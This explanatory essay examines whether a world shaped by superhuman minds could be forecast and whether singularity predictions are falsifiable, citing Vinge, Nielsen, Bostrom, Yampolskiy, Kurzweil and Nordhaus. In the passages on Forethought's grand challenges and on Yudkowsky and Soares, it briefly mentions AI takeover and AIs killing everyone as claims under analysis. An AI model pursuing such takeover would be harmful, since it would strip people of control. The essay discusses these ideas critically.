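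A fair test would apply one forecasting rule to the same technologies for many decades and group the errors by the year each forecast began. Farmer and Lafond's method would work for this, but few cost records are long enough. Only five of their 53 technologies had enough data for a forecast based on 35 yearly changes: transistors, computer memory, aluminium, magnesium and milk.

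## What could still be predicted about a world run by smarter minds?

People could probably still work out what physics rules out in a world run by smarter minds and, if they knew those minds' goals, some of what the minds would achieve. It would be much harder to predict the methods the minds would use, and those methods decide which technologies take off. Most of the replies to Vinge's wall come from the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised. Vinge remarked there that his earlier critics had usually doubted that machines could match human minds at all, while these commenters mostly attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

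### How strong is the claim?

Bostrom called unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since no one could tell which present actions lead to good results. This uncomfortable consequence doesn't make the claim false, because people can be in situations that nobody can control. But someone who works toward a good outcome can't consistently believe the full claim.

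The quantum theorist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". In his view, people can predict an event to some degree if they have reason to give its possible outcomes different probabilities. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified giving Clinton a very high chance. By this standard, the wall version implies that people have no grounds for thinking any future beyond the singularity more likely than any other, a claim Nielsen found ridiculous.

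In an online exchange in July 1998, Dan Clemmensen argued that nobody could assign a probability to any physically possible action by a superintelligence. In *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) recalled replying that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, though other people could. Hanson also offered his own paper, which made mathematical predictions about behaviour after the singularity. Clemmensen (1998), replying under the same title, called the paper well reasoned but objected that it began from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence is built and what it wants.

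That is a good reason to trust Hanson's predictions less. Some futures are still more likely than others, because a reasonable assumption deserves more weight than an unreasonable one. But Clemmensen was right that many such forecasts depend on knowing what the superintelligence wants.

### What physics and mathematics exclude

Nielsen proposed starting by ruling out what the laws of physics forbid, since such forecasts don't depend on anyone's goals. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past. This is a good reason to think that no engineer, however intelligent, will ever send signals faster than light. In 1982 researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts known since the 1920s, so people can discover new limits on future technology without discovering new physics.

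Mathematics also sets limits. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, a computer must find the output of a huge logic circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently, and Nielsen expected the same to be true of exotic future computers. Greater speed helps little with such problems. If each extra symbol in the description doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle descriptions only about twenty symbols longer in the same time.

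Vinge once suggested that after the singularity, any goal people could state and objectively measure would be attainable. He later accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable.

A forecaster can use physical limits to identify quantities that cannot grow explosively. A good solar panel turns about a quarter of the sunlight that reaches it into electricity, so no inventor can raise its output per square metre more than about fourfold. Panels could still become far cheaper or cover far more ground. Computer chips use many thousands of times more energy per operation than the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit of information, so their efficiency could improve far more.

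But a limit on one method may not limit the result. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes an example from the website Arbital, that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. Yet physicists have made minute amounts of gold from other metals in particle accelerators. A chemist who knew nothing about atomic nuclei could have been wrong to conclude that nobody would ever make gold, even if they were right about every chemical reaction. Arbital also gives the counterargument that people of the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, so it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

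### Goldfish, butterflies and people

Hanson thought Vinge's goldfish comparison failed because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought, while people have language and general reasoning. In theories of logic and computation, general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, differ sharply from far more restricted ones, and people are already general systems. They also work in groups, which understand and manage things too complex for any one member. In a separate posting, *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998), Hanson added that if a superintelligence were as incomprehensible to us as we are to ants, this would suggest a terrible failure of the sciences that study minds.

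Damien Sullivan, another participant, pointed out that someone with enough paper and time can carry out any procedure that a computer can. He therefore expected the gap between us and a superintelligence to be like the one between an old computer and a faster one with more memory, rather than the one between a wristwatch and a computer. He admitted that some ideas might have too many parts for a person to hold in memory.

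These arguments weaken the goldfish comparison, but following an explanation is different from forecasting. A person would need millennia to retrace one day's reasoning by the millionfold-faster mind Vinge imagined, and by then the technology it designed that day would be ancient. Hanson and Sullivan give good reasons to doubt that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible forever, but much weaker reasons to think anyone could anticipate them. Nielsen himself warned that understanding something doesn't necessarily make it predictable.

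In an exchange with colleagues, Hal Finney argued that prediction is possible without understanding. A butterfly doesn't understand why people do things, but its instinct to avoid large animals saves it from some of the people who try to catch it. Fleas and cockroaches have thrived in human homes with equally crude models of human behaviour. Finney concluded that we might draw some simple conclusions about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts.

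But insects evolved those instincts over countless generations of living among larger animals, and people have no such experience of superhuman minds. Finney's insects can cope with some familiar human behaviour, but a cockroach's instincts can't warn it of a new invention such as insecticide.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* imagines the world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky is not good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their play. If he had to predict either player's next move, he could only name the move that looks best to him, so he would give the same answer for both. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can predict who will probably win. A passage quoted in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* describes this as predicting the outcome of a process without predicting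 any of its intermediate steps.

A commenter there objected that the same is true of a coin. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but about half of a large number of tosses will come up heads, and the coin isn't intelligent. In the discussion of *Belief in Intelligence*, someone else explained the difference with a pinball machine. If people know the chance that the ball will bounce left or right at each point, they can prove that it will reach the bottom. In principle, they could predict the result of Kasparov's game in the same way, from a complete table of his chances of making each move in every position. Nobody has such a table, so they need to know that he is trying to win.

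Chess ratings show how a gap in ability can improve a forecast. Under the usual formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score 76 percent of the available points on average. This rises to 91 percent with a 400-point gap and 99 percent with an 800-point gap. As the gap widens, the winner becomes easier to predict, even though the weaker player finds the other's moves harder to guess. In this case, greater intelligence doesn't destroy foresight as Vinge thought it would.

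The forecast works because Kasparov wants to win, the rules are fixed and his opponent is weaker. If two equally capable superintelligences had opposing goals, a forecaster who knew both goals would still have only an even chance of naming the winner. And if nobody knew a superintelligence's goal, knowing that it would probably succeed would be of little use.

### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

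Yampolskiy accepts that outcomes can be predictable. His claim is that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its ultimate goals. He gives a short proof by contradiction, which runs as follows with its intermediate steps filled in:

1. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict its decisions.
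3. That person could make the same decisions, by working out what the superintelligence would do and then doing it.
4. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof works only if "accurately" means getting every decision right, in time to act on the prediction. Someone who predicted 99 decisions in 100 might still be much less intelligent than the superintelligence, whose advantage could lie in the hundredth. Some decisions are also trivial to predict, such as the best chess player's next move when only one move is legal. The proof also doesn't cover a person who predicts the superintelligence by running a copy of it, since the copy would be doing the thinking.

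Yampolskiy himself notes that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. He points out that the developers of Deep Blue, a chess computer, didn't know which moves it would make in a game, but they knew it would try to win.

The proof is not specific to superhuman minds. If we replace the superintelligence with Kasparov and intelligence with chess skill, the same proof shows that no weaker player can predict all his moves. People have always lived among others who were better at something, and they have still made useful forecasts. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect foresight to fail suddenly when machines overtake us.

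A long sequence of decisions is hard to predict even when each decision is fairly predictable. A forecaster with a 90 percent chance of predicting each decision correctly would have only a 1.5 percent chance of getting forty in a row right. The overall pattern may still be predictable. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these, the only way to learn the exact result is to run every step, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found that simpler rules could reproduce their large-scale behaviour without the small details.

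### From goals to technologies

If outcomes are easier to predict than actions, forecasters need to work out what a superintelligence would want. One approach is to look for things that would help with almost any goal. Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread into space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Space contains energy and raw materials, which would be useful for most purposes. Yampolskiy likewise expects sufficiently intelligent agents to share intermediate goals, whatever they ultimately want.

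No clear evidence supports Bostrom's example of an expanding sphere. At half the speed of light, such a sphere would cross our galaxy in about 200,000 years, a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years, yet none seems to have reached us. Perhaps no earlier civilisation in the galaxy built a superintelligence, which would be consistent with Bostrom's prediction. Or perhaps some did and their creations did not expand into space, which would contradict it.

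Bostrom's other approach was to start with the creators' values. If the creators choose the superintelligence's values, a forecaster can ask what values influential people are likely to hold when it is built. Each set of values would lead toward a different end state, so the future might follow one of a fairly small number of "tracks". Bostrom thought a superintelligence would keep its most fundamental values, since there is no reason to expect it to rebel as a human might.

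This works only if the creators give the superintelligence the values they intend, and Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake. He also saw that knowing its values might reveal little about the physical result. Someone could be certain that a superintelligence wanted to create as much pleasure as possible and still have no idea how it would arrange matter to do so.

Choosing between technologies is difficult for the same reason. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure that superhuman minds would want far more energy, and can think of ten equally promising ways to produce it, from fusion reactors to solar collectors in space. Each has a 9 percent chance of being the main source, or less if the list is incomplete. The forecaster could be right to expect a large increase in energy production and still be very likely to invest in the wrong source.

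The order in which technologies arrive is also hard to predict. Five technologies can arrive in 120 different orders, even if all five are certain to arrive. The order can matter a great deal, for instance when a new weapon appears ten years before a defence against it.

Arbital points out that people can recognise intelligent design without knowing the designer's aims. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even if we had no idea what the machine was for. But this reasoning requires a finished machine to examine. A forecaster has to predict the machine from its function, which is harder because many different machines can serve the same function.

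### Would the physical world slow things down?

Max More, another contributor to the 1998 discussion, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, its effects would be gradual. A superintelligence would have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and get slower people and organisations to cooperate. Businesses had used computers for decades before seeing clear gains in productivity, because they first had to reorganise their work.

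If More is right, forecasters could keep using what they know about factories and institutions for some time after superintelligence arrives. Suppose a new battery takes four years to design and six more to test and put into mass production. Even if a superintelligence designed it instantly, investors would still have six years to watch the tests and the construction of the factories.

More's argument assumes that advanced robotics and nanotechnology do not arrive before superintelligence. If they did, a superintelligence could build things without waiting for people. In reply to a similar argument from the writer Gregory Benford, Vinge said that superhuman minds would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on the people left behind. In September 1998 Vinge ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely scenario, though he said it was foolish to bet.

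Neither More nor Vinge had evidence of how long superhuman minds would depend on human industry. Even a long dependence would mainly help forecasters predict the first years after superintelligence arrives. Once those minds had replaced human factories, knowledge of the factories would not help forecasters predict what came next.

### A list of challenges for a fast decade

In Forethought's 2025 paper on the intelligence explosion, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse try to list what very rapid progress would bring. They call the main items grand challenges. These include an AI takeover, new weapons of mass destruction, and new ways to concentrate power or make one set of values permanent. They also expect a race to grab resources in space and the creation of digital beings that deserve moral consideration. The list also includes possible benefits, such as great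 improvements in people's lives and in their ability to make decisions together.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their estimate of the speed of this progress on how much research AI could do. According to Forethought's summary, they expect a century of progress in a decade even without a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software, and even if computing power stops growing soon and algorithms improve more slowly than they do now.

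One thought experiment illustrates the disruption by squeezing the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. It gives a sense of how little time people would have to respond, but it can't show which challenges would arise next.

By their definition, a development is a grand challenge if it raises important decisions that are hard to reverse. This makes the list more useful for preparation than for forecasting. A new weapon of mass destruction would be worth preparing for even if it had only a 5 percent chance of appearing, but an investor would want to know how likely each item was.

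We can get some idea of how well such a list might hold up by imagining one from 1925. A careful author could have included far more destructive weapons, since H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. The author could also reasonably have included dictators using new technology to control people, since Mussolini was already in power in Italy. But the author would hardly have thought of damage to the ozone layer, because the refrigerants that caused much of it were not used until around 1930. As with lists of candidate technologies, the broadest entries would have held up best.

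The paper is also a weak test of Vinge's wall, because his claim concerns minds far more capable than human researchers. The acceleration in the paper requires only AI that can do those researchers' work, and people might still be able to follow what such AI was doing.

### What is left of the wall

In Vinge's defence, knowing a few limits may leave open almost everything people care about. Picking out the right future from a million equally likely ones would take about twenty yes-or-no questions. If physics excluded nine tenths of those futures, that would answer only about three of the questions. The other seventeen could include whether people survive and who holds power. Nielsen, who argued for excluding futures, was unsure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

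Vinge also gave a reason to doubt economic predictions about superhuman minds. Bostrom had suggested that if several of them competed, economic rationality would make parts of their behaviour predictable. In a 1996 scenario attached to his replies, Vinge imagined a worldwide network of minds that constantly merge and divide. He compared them with bacteria, which exchange genes, and with companies, whose knowledge can outlast their failure. A competitor's behaviour is hard to predict if it might soon merge with its rival.

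Companies already merge and split, yet economists can still predict some of what they do, such as using less of a material when its price rises. Economic forecasts would be less reliable in Vinge's scenario, but they would still have some value.

The claim that everything beyond superintelligence is unknowable is therefore too strong. Even if people knew the goals of superhuman minds perfectly, they could not expect to predict which designs those minds would come up with or in what order. If they didn't know the goals, they would also lose most of their ability to predict outcomes. They could then base predictions only on physical limits, the wide usefulness of a few things such as energy, and whatever they could learn from slow-moving factories and institutions. This narrower limit on prediction is close to the mild form of Vinge's claim, that progress would become less understandable than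 it was in the past.

How much people could foresee would depend partly on how well they understood the minds they had built. Yampolskiy quotes a suggestion by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that by inspecting a smarter agent's design, people may be able to predict the consequences of running it, even if they can't predict its exact actions. They might learn from such an inspection that a superintelligence would use far more energy, but an investor would not learn which of two batteries to back or whether the superintelligence would have any use for batteries.

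## Is the claim unfalsifiable?

People can test a claim about the singularity if it includes a date and a description of what would count as the singularity. No one can refute the bare claim that it will happen some day, although events could confirm it.

Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, also argued that a statement is scientific only if some possible observation would show it to be false. Einstein's theory of gravity met this standard because it predicted a specific amount by which the sun would bend starlight, and astronomers could have measured a different amount during the 1919 eclipse.

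An unfalsifiable statement can still be true. No search can refute the statement that a black swan exists somewhere, because there is always another lake to check, but finding one black swan confirms it. By contrast, one black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it.

Critics who call the singularity unfalsifiable have four different complaints:

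- believers can always move the date
- nobody can check a claim about an unknowable world
- the horizon moves as people approach it, so they never reach it
- the word "singularity" has no definite meaning

### Can believers always move the date?

The computer scientist Erik Larson, in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the myth as the belief that AI's arrival is "inevitable, and only a matter of time". This belief has no deadline, so no amount of waiting could refute it. But Larson's main complaint is about evidence. *Ghosts in the machine* (Broad, 2021) reports his view that there is no good scientific reason to believe the myth. He also accepts that people could recognise human-level AI if it came. In FARSIGHT's interview *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, he says that Alan Turing's test still holds up. A machine passes that test if people who converse with it in writing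 can't tell it from a person.

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and neither date has changed in about twenty years. The publisher of his 2024 book traces the 2029 date to his books of 1999 and 2005, and The New Republic's *The Prophet* notes that he has kept to the mid-century date he gave in 2005. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* (2021) quotes the business professors Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith as saying that as 2029 gets closer, Kurzweil "talks more about 2045". They suggested that he was moving his date, but the two dates are for different events.

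Kurzweil has also bet on the first date, 2029. IEEE Spectrum reports that he wagered $20,000 against the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass as human by then. The terms require judges to interview each candidate for two hours, so a chatbot that fools people for five minutes would not be enough. If no machine passes, Kurzweil loses the bet, regardless of what he then says about 2045.

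Other forecasts have already failed. Funk and Smith cite a 1970 forecast that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. By 1978 it had proved wrong, so it was testable. Popper made a similar point about Marxism. He thought some of Marx's early predictions were testable and had failed, and he blamed Marx's followers for reinterpreting the theory to save it. If a forecaster names a new date after the old one passes, the old prediction is still refuted, and we have a reason to trust the forecaster less.

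The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the previous thirty years. Vinge therefore gave calendar years, 2005 and 2030, so that nobody could later push back the deadline.

### Do forecasters pick dates that suit them?

A well-known suspicion is that people expect the singularity just in time to save their own lives. In 1993 the MIT researcher Pattie Maes gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted that they would be able to copy their minds into computers. She found that the predicted dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy.

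In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly reports that Maes did not keep her data, so he collected predictions of the singularity himself and compared them with the predictors' birth dates. In half the cases, the predictor could expect to see the singularity if he lived to 100. Kelly generalized this into the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, which holds that favourable predictions about future technology mostly fall within the predictor's lifetime.

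Kelly's own figures hardly support the law. Only half of the predictions fit it, not most, and that count assumes a generous lifespan of 100 years, which lets a forty-year-old fit the pattern by naming any date in the next sixty years.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked for the narrower pattern that Maes had reported. Armstrong and Sotala had 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only 12 of the 55 predicted dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17 percent would have fallen in such a ten-year window by chance.

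AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a second check on a later version of the same data. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive before they died, older people should expect a shorter wait. The correlation between age and expected wait was −0.017, which is practically zero. AI Impacts adds that the law might still hold for predictions about mind uploading, since uploading would save people from death more directly than human-level AI would.

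Armstrong and Sotala did find weak evidence for a different habit. About 36 percent of the predictions they studied put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. That range suits a forecaster because it is close enough to make present work seem important but too far away for anyone to check the prediction during the forecaster's current career.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also concluded that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a spreadsheet mistake. The column they had read as "expert" recorded how a person had arrived at a date, so some people appeared in both groups. After Armstrong sorted the predictors again, 27 percent of AI researchers, 54 percent of people working on general AI, and 36 percent of predictors overall expected AI in 10 to 25 years.

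If each new generation of forecasters names a date twenty years away, the expected date gets a year later every year, even though nobody changes their mind. This is a good reason to distrust the date, but each prediction can still be tested, and 15 of those in Armstrong and Sotala's collection had already failed.

### How could anyone check a claim about the unknowable?

The claim that people can know nothing about the world after superintelligence is about what they can foresee beforehand, so they could test it by writing down forecasts now and scoring them later. Observations of that world could therefore count against the claim, though it may seem that none could.

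Suppose forecasters answer twenty yes-or-no questions about life after superintelligence, each with an even chance of being guessed correctly. Someone guessing would get sixteen or more right only about 0.6 percent of the time, so forecasters who scored sixteen probably knew something, provided the questions did not all depend on the same event. The questions would have to leave out physics, because Bostrom's version of the claim allowed that people might still deduce some things from physical laws.

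The strong form of Vinge's claim, that nothing is foreseeable, is easier to refute than the mild form, that progress will be harder to understand than before. The strong form is wrong if any sort of forecast reliably beats guessing, whereas the mild form allows for many successful forecasts. To test the mild form, researchers would have to compare forecast errors from before and after superintelligence arrived, using forecasts made equally far ahead.

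The online critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offers no theory that data could falsify. The book's thesis is that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours and will kill everyone once they are more powerful than people. If this came true, nobody would be left to record it. But people could record that it had failed by living for decades alongside far more powerful AIs trained in this way. The claim is therefore falsifiable, though this test would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build the machines. Researchers can test part of the claim earlier by studying the preferences of today's AIs.

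Vinge's claim would be untestable if unknowability were part of the singularity's definition. Vinge (2007) came close to defining it that way in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, where he described the singularity as an event beyond which things are unimaginable to us and remarked that this makes long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition". If superhuman minds arrived and people found the new world fairly easy to follow, a defender of that definition could reply that the singularity had not happened yet, and could say the same after every later advance.

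Bostrom's 1998 question about what to call such a case was therefore substantive. If "singularity" means the arrival of superhuman minds, then the claim that those minds are unknowable is a separate one that could turn out false.

### Does the horizon move as we approach it?

Kelly argues in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the singularity is an illusion of perspective. The part of an exponential curve that looks steep moves whenever someone extends the graph, so people in any period of exponential growth would see a singularity just ahead. When Kelly reposted the essay twenty years after writing it, he added a note that the singularity will always seem about to happen, even if the real change is already past.

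His argument works against anyone who defines the singularity relative to the present. Suppose computing power doubles every year, and someone says the singularity will come when computers are a thousand times more powerful than they are now. That point is always ten years away. But if the definition is a thousand times the power of computers in 2026, the date stays fixed at 2036.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agrees with Kelly that growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a single moment, but replies that the same percentage growth matters more at a higher level. When the early Internet grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 20 million, and although the curve had the same shape, the effect on the world was far greater.

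Kurzweil is right that the level matters, and the definitions that use minds also set a level. Whether a given machine outperforms the best people of 2026 in nearly every field doesn't depend on the year someone asks. The date of a finite-time singularity doesn't move later as time passes, either. With the same constants, von Foerster's population equation gives the same date in November 2026 regardless of the year someone does the calculation.

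Tim Tyler objects in *The Singularity is Nonsense* that human intelligence is not a single level. People's scores on intelligence tests vary widely, and machines are far ahead of us at some tasks and far behind at others, so they will overtake us gradually. He predicts that nobody will ever look back and give the singularity a date.

That may well be true, but a blurred boundary is different from one that recedes. Nobody can name the minute when evening becomes night, yet everyone agrees that it is dark at midnight. The soft takeoff that Vinge described would have a blurred boundary like this.

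If people improved their own minds along the way, as Moravec hoped to do, the standard of "smarter than any human" really would keep rising. The remedy is again to use a fixed comparison, in this case people as they are now.

Tyler also offers a rival explanation for our lack of foresight. Small uncertainties grow at different speeds for different things, so some events are unpredictable after a few seconds and others are predictable for billions of years. This suggests a way to tell the gradual version of the claim from the wall. If foresight only fades, forecasts about population, prices and politics should fail at different distances into the future, whereas with a wall most of them should fail together, soon after superhuman minds arrive.

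Kelly also argues that people inside a great transition can't perceive it. He imagines cavemen around a fire, one of whom announces that they are talking in words. The others have no idea what he means, because language arrived too gradually for them to notice. Kelly therefore expected life to seem ordinary for the next hundred years. This prediction is also testable, because a takeoff lasting less than 100 hours, Vinge's hard case, would refute it.

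### Is the word empty?

The most sweeping complaint is that "singularity" means nothing definite, so there is nothing to test. One philosophical argument for dropping the word offers believers a choice of three readings:

1. Taken literally, a singularity is a point where some quantity becomes infinite. Such points appear in equations but probably never in nature. A simple formula for water spiralling down a drain, for example, gives it infinite speed at the centre.
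2. Taken as a metaphor, it is a technological transformation of human life, which believers expect because progress is accelerating. But the same data fit an S-curve, so the acceleration will probably end.
3. If the word has neither sense, it is nonsense. Claims that contain it are then unfalsifiable, and believing them is pseudoscience.

On the third reading, the claims are untestable because the word is nonsense. The argument assumes that the word is nonsense without proving it, and the first two readings both give the word a meaning.

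A claim can't be both untestable and refuted by data. If data on technology can show that acceleration is ending, they count against a prediction of further acceleration, which makes that prediction testable. A critic can consistently call one person's version of the claim false and another's untestable, but must then work out which version each person holds.

When present data fit both an exponential and an S-curve, later data can still distinguish them. The scholar Andrey Korotayev has made a prediction that later data could test. Several curves of world history, including Kurzweil's milestones, fit equations that reach infinity between 2027 and 2029. Korotayev interprets those dates as the point where acceleration gives way to slowing. If he is right, the gaps between major milestones should stop shrinking from about then. People may need decades to agree on which new events count as milestones,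 but those events can still show whether he was right.

Another version of the complaint is that the word "singularity" covers too much. If it means whatever we can't predict, then the stock market and the weather are singularities too. This is a fair objection to careless definitions. But forecasters can say a good deal about both, such as that share prices will swing more widely in some years than in others and that July in London will be warmer than January. The wall version is the much more specific claim that people can't know even this sort of thing about the world after superintelligence.

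Some critics call belief in the singularity a matter of faith. Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues argued in 2012 that believers are fideists, people who believe without support from reasoning or observation. They did not conclude that the singularity won't happen. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that belief in it can seem religious, with superhuman AI as the new god and mind uploading as eternal life. He mocks one forecaster's followers for treating 2029 as the year of their salvation.

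These criticisms concern people's reasons for believing, and they may be right about many believers. But a belief held for bad reasons can still be testable. A gambler may be certain, on faith, that a particular horse will win on Saturday, and the race will show whether he was right. The same applies to the believers Brooks describes, because their prophet named a specific year.

### What would have shown Vinge wrong?

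Vinge said in advance what would count against his prediction. In 1993 he wrote that if the singularity was not coming, computer hardware would stop improving at its usual pace in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further progress. This did not happen, and computing kept getting much cheaper.

By 2007 Vinge thought that software was the likelier obstacle. In his talk that year he described what people would see if nobody ever learned to write programs that could use the new hardware:

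- human software engineers would still have to create software
- ambitious software projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it
- large automated systems would cause spectacular accidents
- buyers would lose interest in more powerful computers, so manufacturers would slow down, even with no physical barrier in the way
- simple, regular hardware such as data storage would keep improving longest

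Vinge imagined ageing enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around old people's homes and asking where the singularity was. In another talk, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he had described a similar future in which hardware and software reach a lasting balance and programmers think they will finally have time to do things properly.

Most of these signs were absent in 2026. AI was doing a growing share of the programming at AI companies, and spending on hardware for AI was still growing fast. This counts against the particular failure Vinge described, but it is weaker evidence that the singularity is coming. Progress could still stall for other reasons, such as a shortage of electricity or, as Thorstad emphasises, the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

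Vinge's signs of success are less useful. In 1993 he expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until it caused mass unemployment, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. Both could happen without superhuman minds. The second would also be hard to disprove, because there is no agreed measure of how quickly a radical idea becomes commonplace.

Vinge's dates are a better test. In his original talk, quoted in History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, he predicted that people would have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in March 2023. No superhuman mind existed then, but a defender could say that the means did, because the existing chips and training methods only needed more money. "Technological means" is loose enough that the two sides could argue indefinitely about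 whether the prediction came true.

The window from 2005 to 2030 is clearer because it refers to the event itself. In a talk that the Long Now Foundation (2004) summarised, the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling observed that it was almost 2005 and the world was "still intelligible". Vinge could have agreed, since he had said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005. As of October 2026, the window has a little over four years left, and people do not agree that any existing machine counts as a superhuman mind.

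Vinge said only that he would be surprised if the singularity came after 2030, so its failure to arrive by then would count against his reasoning without refuting it. Suppose his reasoning gave a 90 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and a sceptic's gave 10 percent. If it doesn't arrive by then, someone who had trusted both equally should put a 10 percent chance on Vinge's reasoning being the better guide.

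He also made an exception for catastrophes when, in 2007, he called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. If a nuclear war stopped progress in 2028 and no singularity occurred in the period he predicted, we would learn little about whether he had been right about computers. The exception is reasonable, but it means we can test his claim only if no such disaster happens.

### Economic tests

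The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in national statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (working paper 2015, journal article 2021). He reasoned that if computers could replace workers in almost every task, economic growth would accelerate, and the change would begin to show before growth became extreme. Productivity would grow faster each year, and capital (machines, buildings and software) would grow faster relative to output. The owners of capital would receive a rising share of income, and information technology would make up a rising share of capital.

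Most of the tests came out negative. Neither productivity growth nor the growth of capital relative to output was accelerating. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, but slowly. A slow rise is consistent with a very distant singularity. For example, if capital's share of income started at 40 percent and rose by half a percentage point a year, it would take eighty years to reach 80 percent. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and he kept that conclusion in the 2021 version.

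These tests can refute the claim that the economy is already taking off. They are less good at ruling out a takeoff soon, because growth can change quickly and Nordhaus's data predate the current AI boom. They also can't test the claim about foresight, because people could predict the changes in an economy growing by 30 percent a year and fail to predict those in one growing by 2 percent.

### Claims that people can check now

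In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. The event horizon claim is hard to disprove. Someone who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing special when crossing the event horizon, so by that analogy an ordinary-looking year is no evidence against the claim. His later statement that we are now in the singularity is also hard to disprove, because it names no decisive moment.

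The second part is easier to check. If a takeoff has started, AI should improve faster and faster, so several years of slowing progress would show that Altman was wrong. In the same essay he said that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. That forecast has a date, but it is hard to test because he said only that they "might" arrive, and because some robots have done real-world tasks for decades.

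Other recent forecasts are more precise. A paper by more than twenty researchers, which the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on in September 2026, tentatively extrapolated that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Testing this would require choosing the projects beforehand and deciding how much human help to allow.

| Claim | What would show it wrong | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
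| The singularity will happen some day | nothing | never |
| The singularity will never happen | a superhuman mind that transforms human affairs | any time |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | no machine passes the test in his bet | end of 2029 |
| Vinge: superhuman minds between 2005 and 2030 | no such mind, and no catastrophe that stopped progress | end of 2030 |
| Kelly: life will seem ordinary for a century | a sudden break that everyone notices | any time before 2106 |
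| Altman: the takeoff has started | several years of slowing AI progress | around 2030 |
| AI could automate months-long research by mid-2028 | AI fails at projects chosen in advance | mid-2028 |

The claims in the first two rows are opposites, but only one of them can be refuted. A singularity would refute the sceptic's "never", but no length of time without one would refute the believer's "some day". The charge of unfalsifiability therefore applies only to the believer's claim, although people sometimes argue that it can't favour either side because the denial of an unfalsifiable claim must be unfalsifiable too.

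Anthropic has set a threshold that is met only if AI doubles the pace of AI progress and keeps it doubled. In September 2026, the company reported that this had not happened. Because it chose the threshold in advance, it can't easily count every impressive new model as the start of a takeoff.

The threshold is still hard to measure, because Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. Suppose its models gained 8 points on a test last year and 16 this year. The pace has doubled, but the company may also have hired more researchers and bought more chips. If those alone would have brought a gain of 12 points, AI multiplied the pace by only about 1.3. The estimate of 12 is a judgement made by Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer.

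Even a clear doubling would show only that progress had accelerated. To test whether people had also lost the ability to predict which technologies would take off, we would need a list of technologies, written before the doubling, with forecasters' estimates of the chance that each would take off in the following ten years. If the technologies rated likely took off no more often than the rest, the estimates were no help in predicting which ones would.
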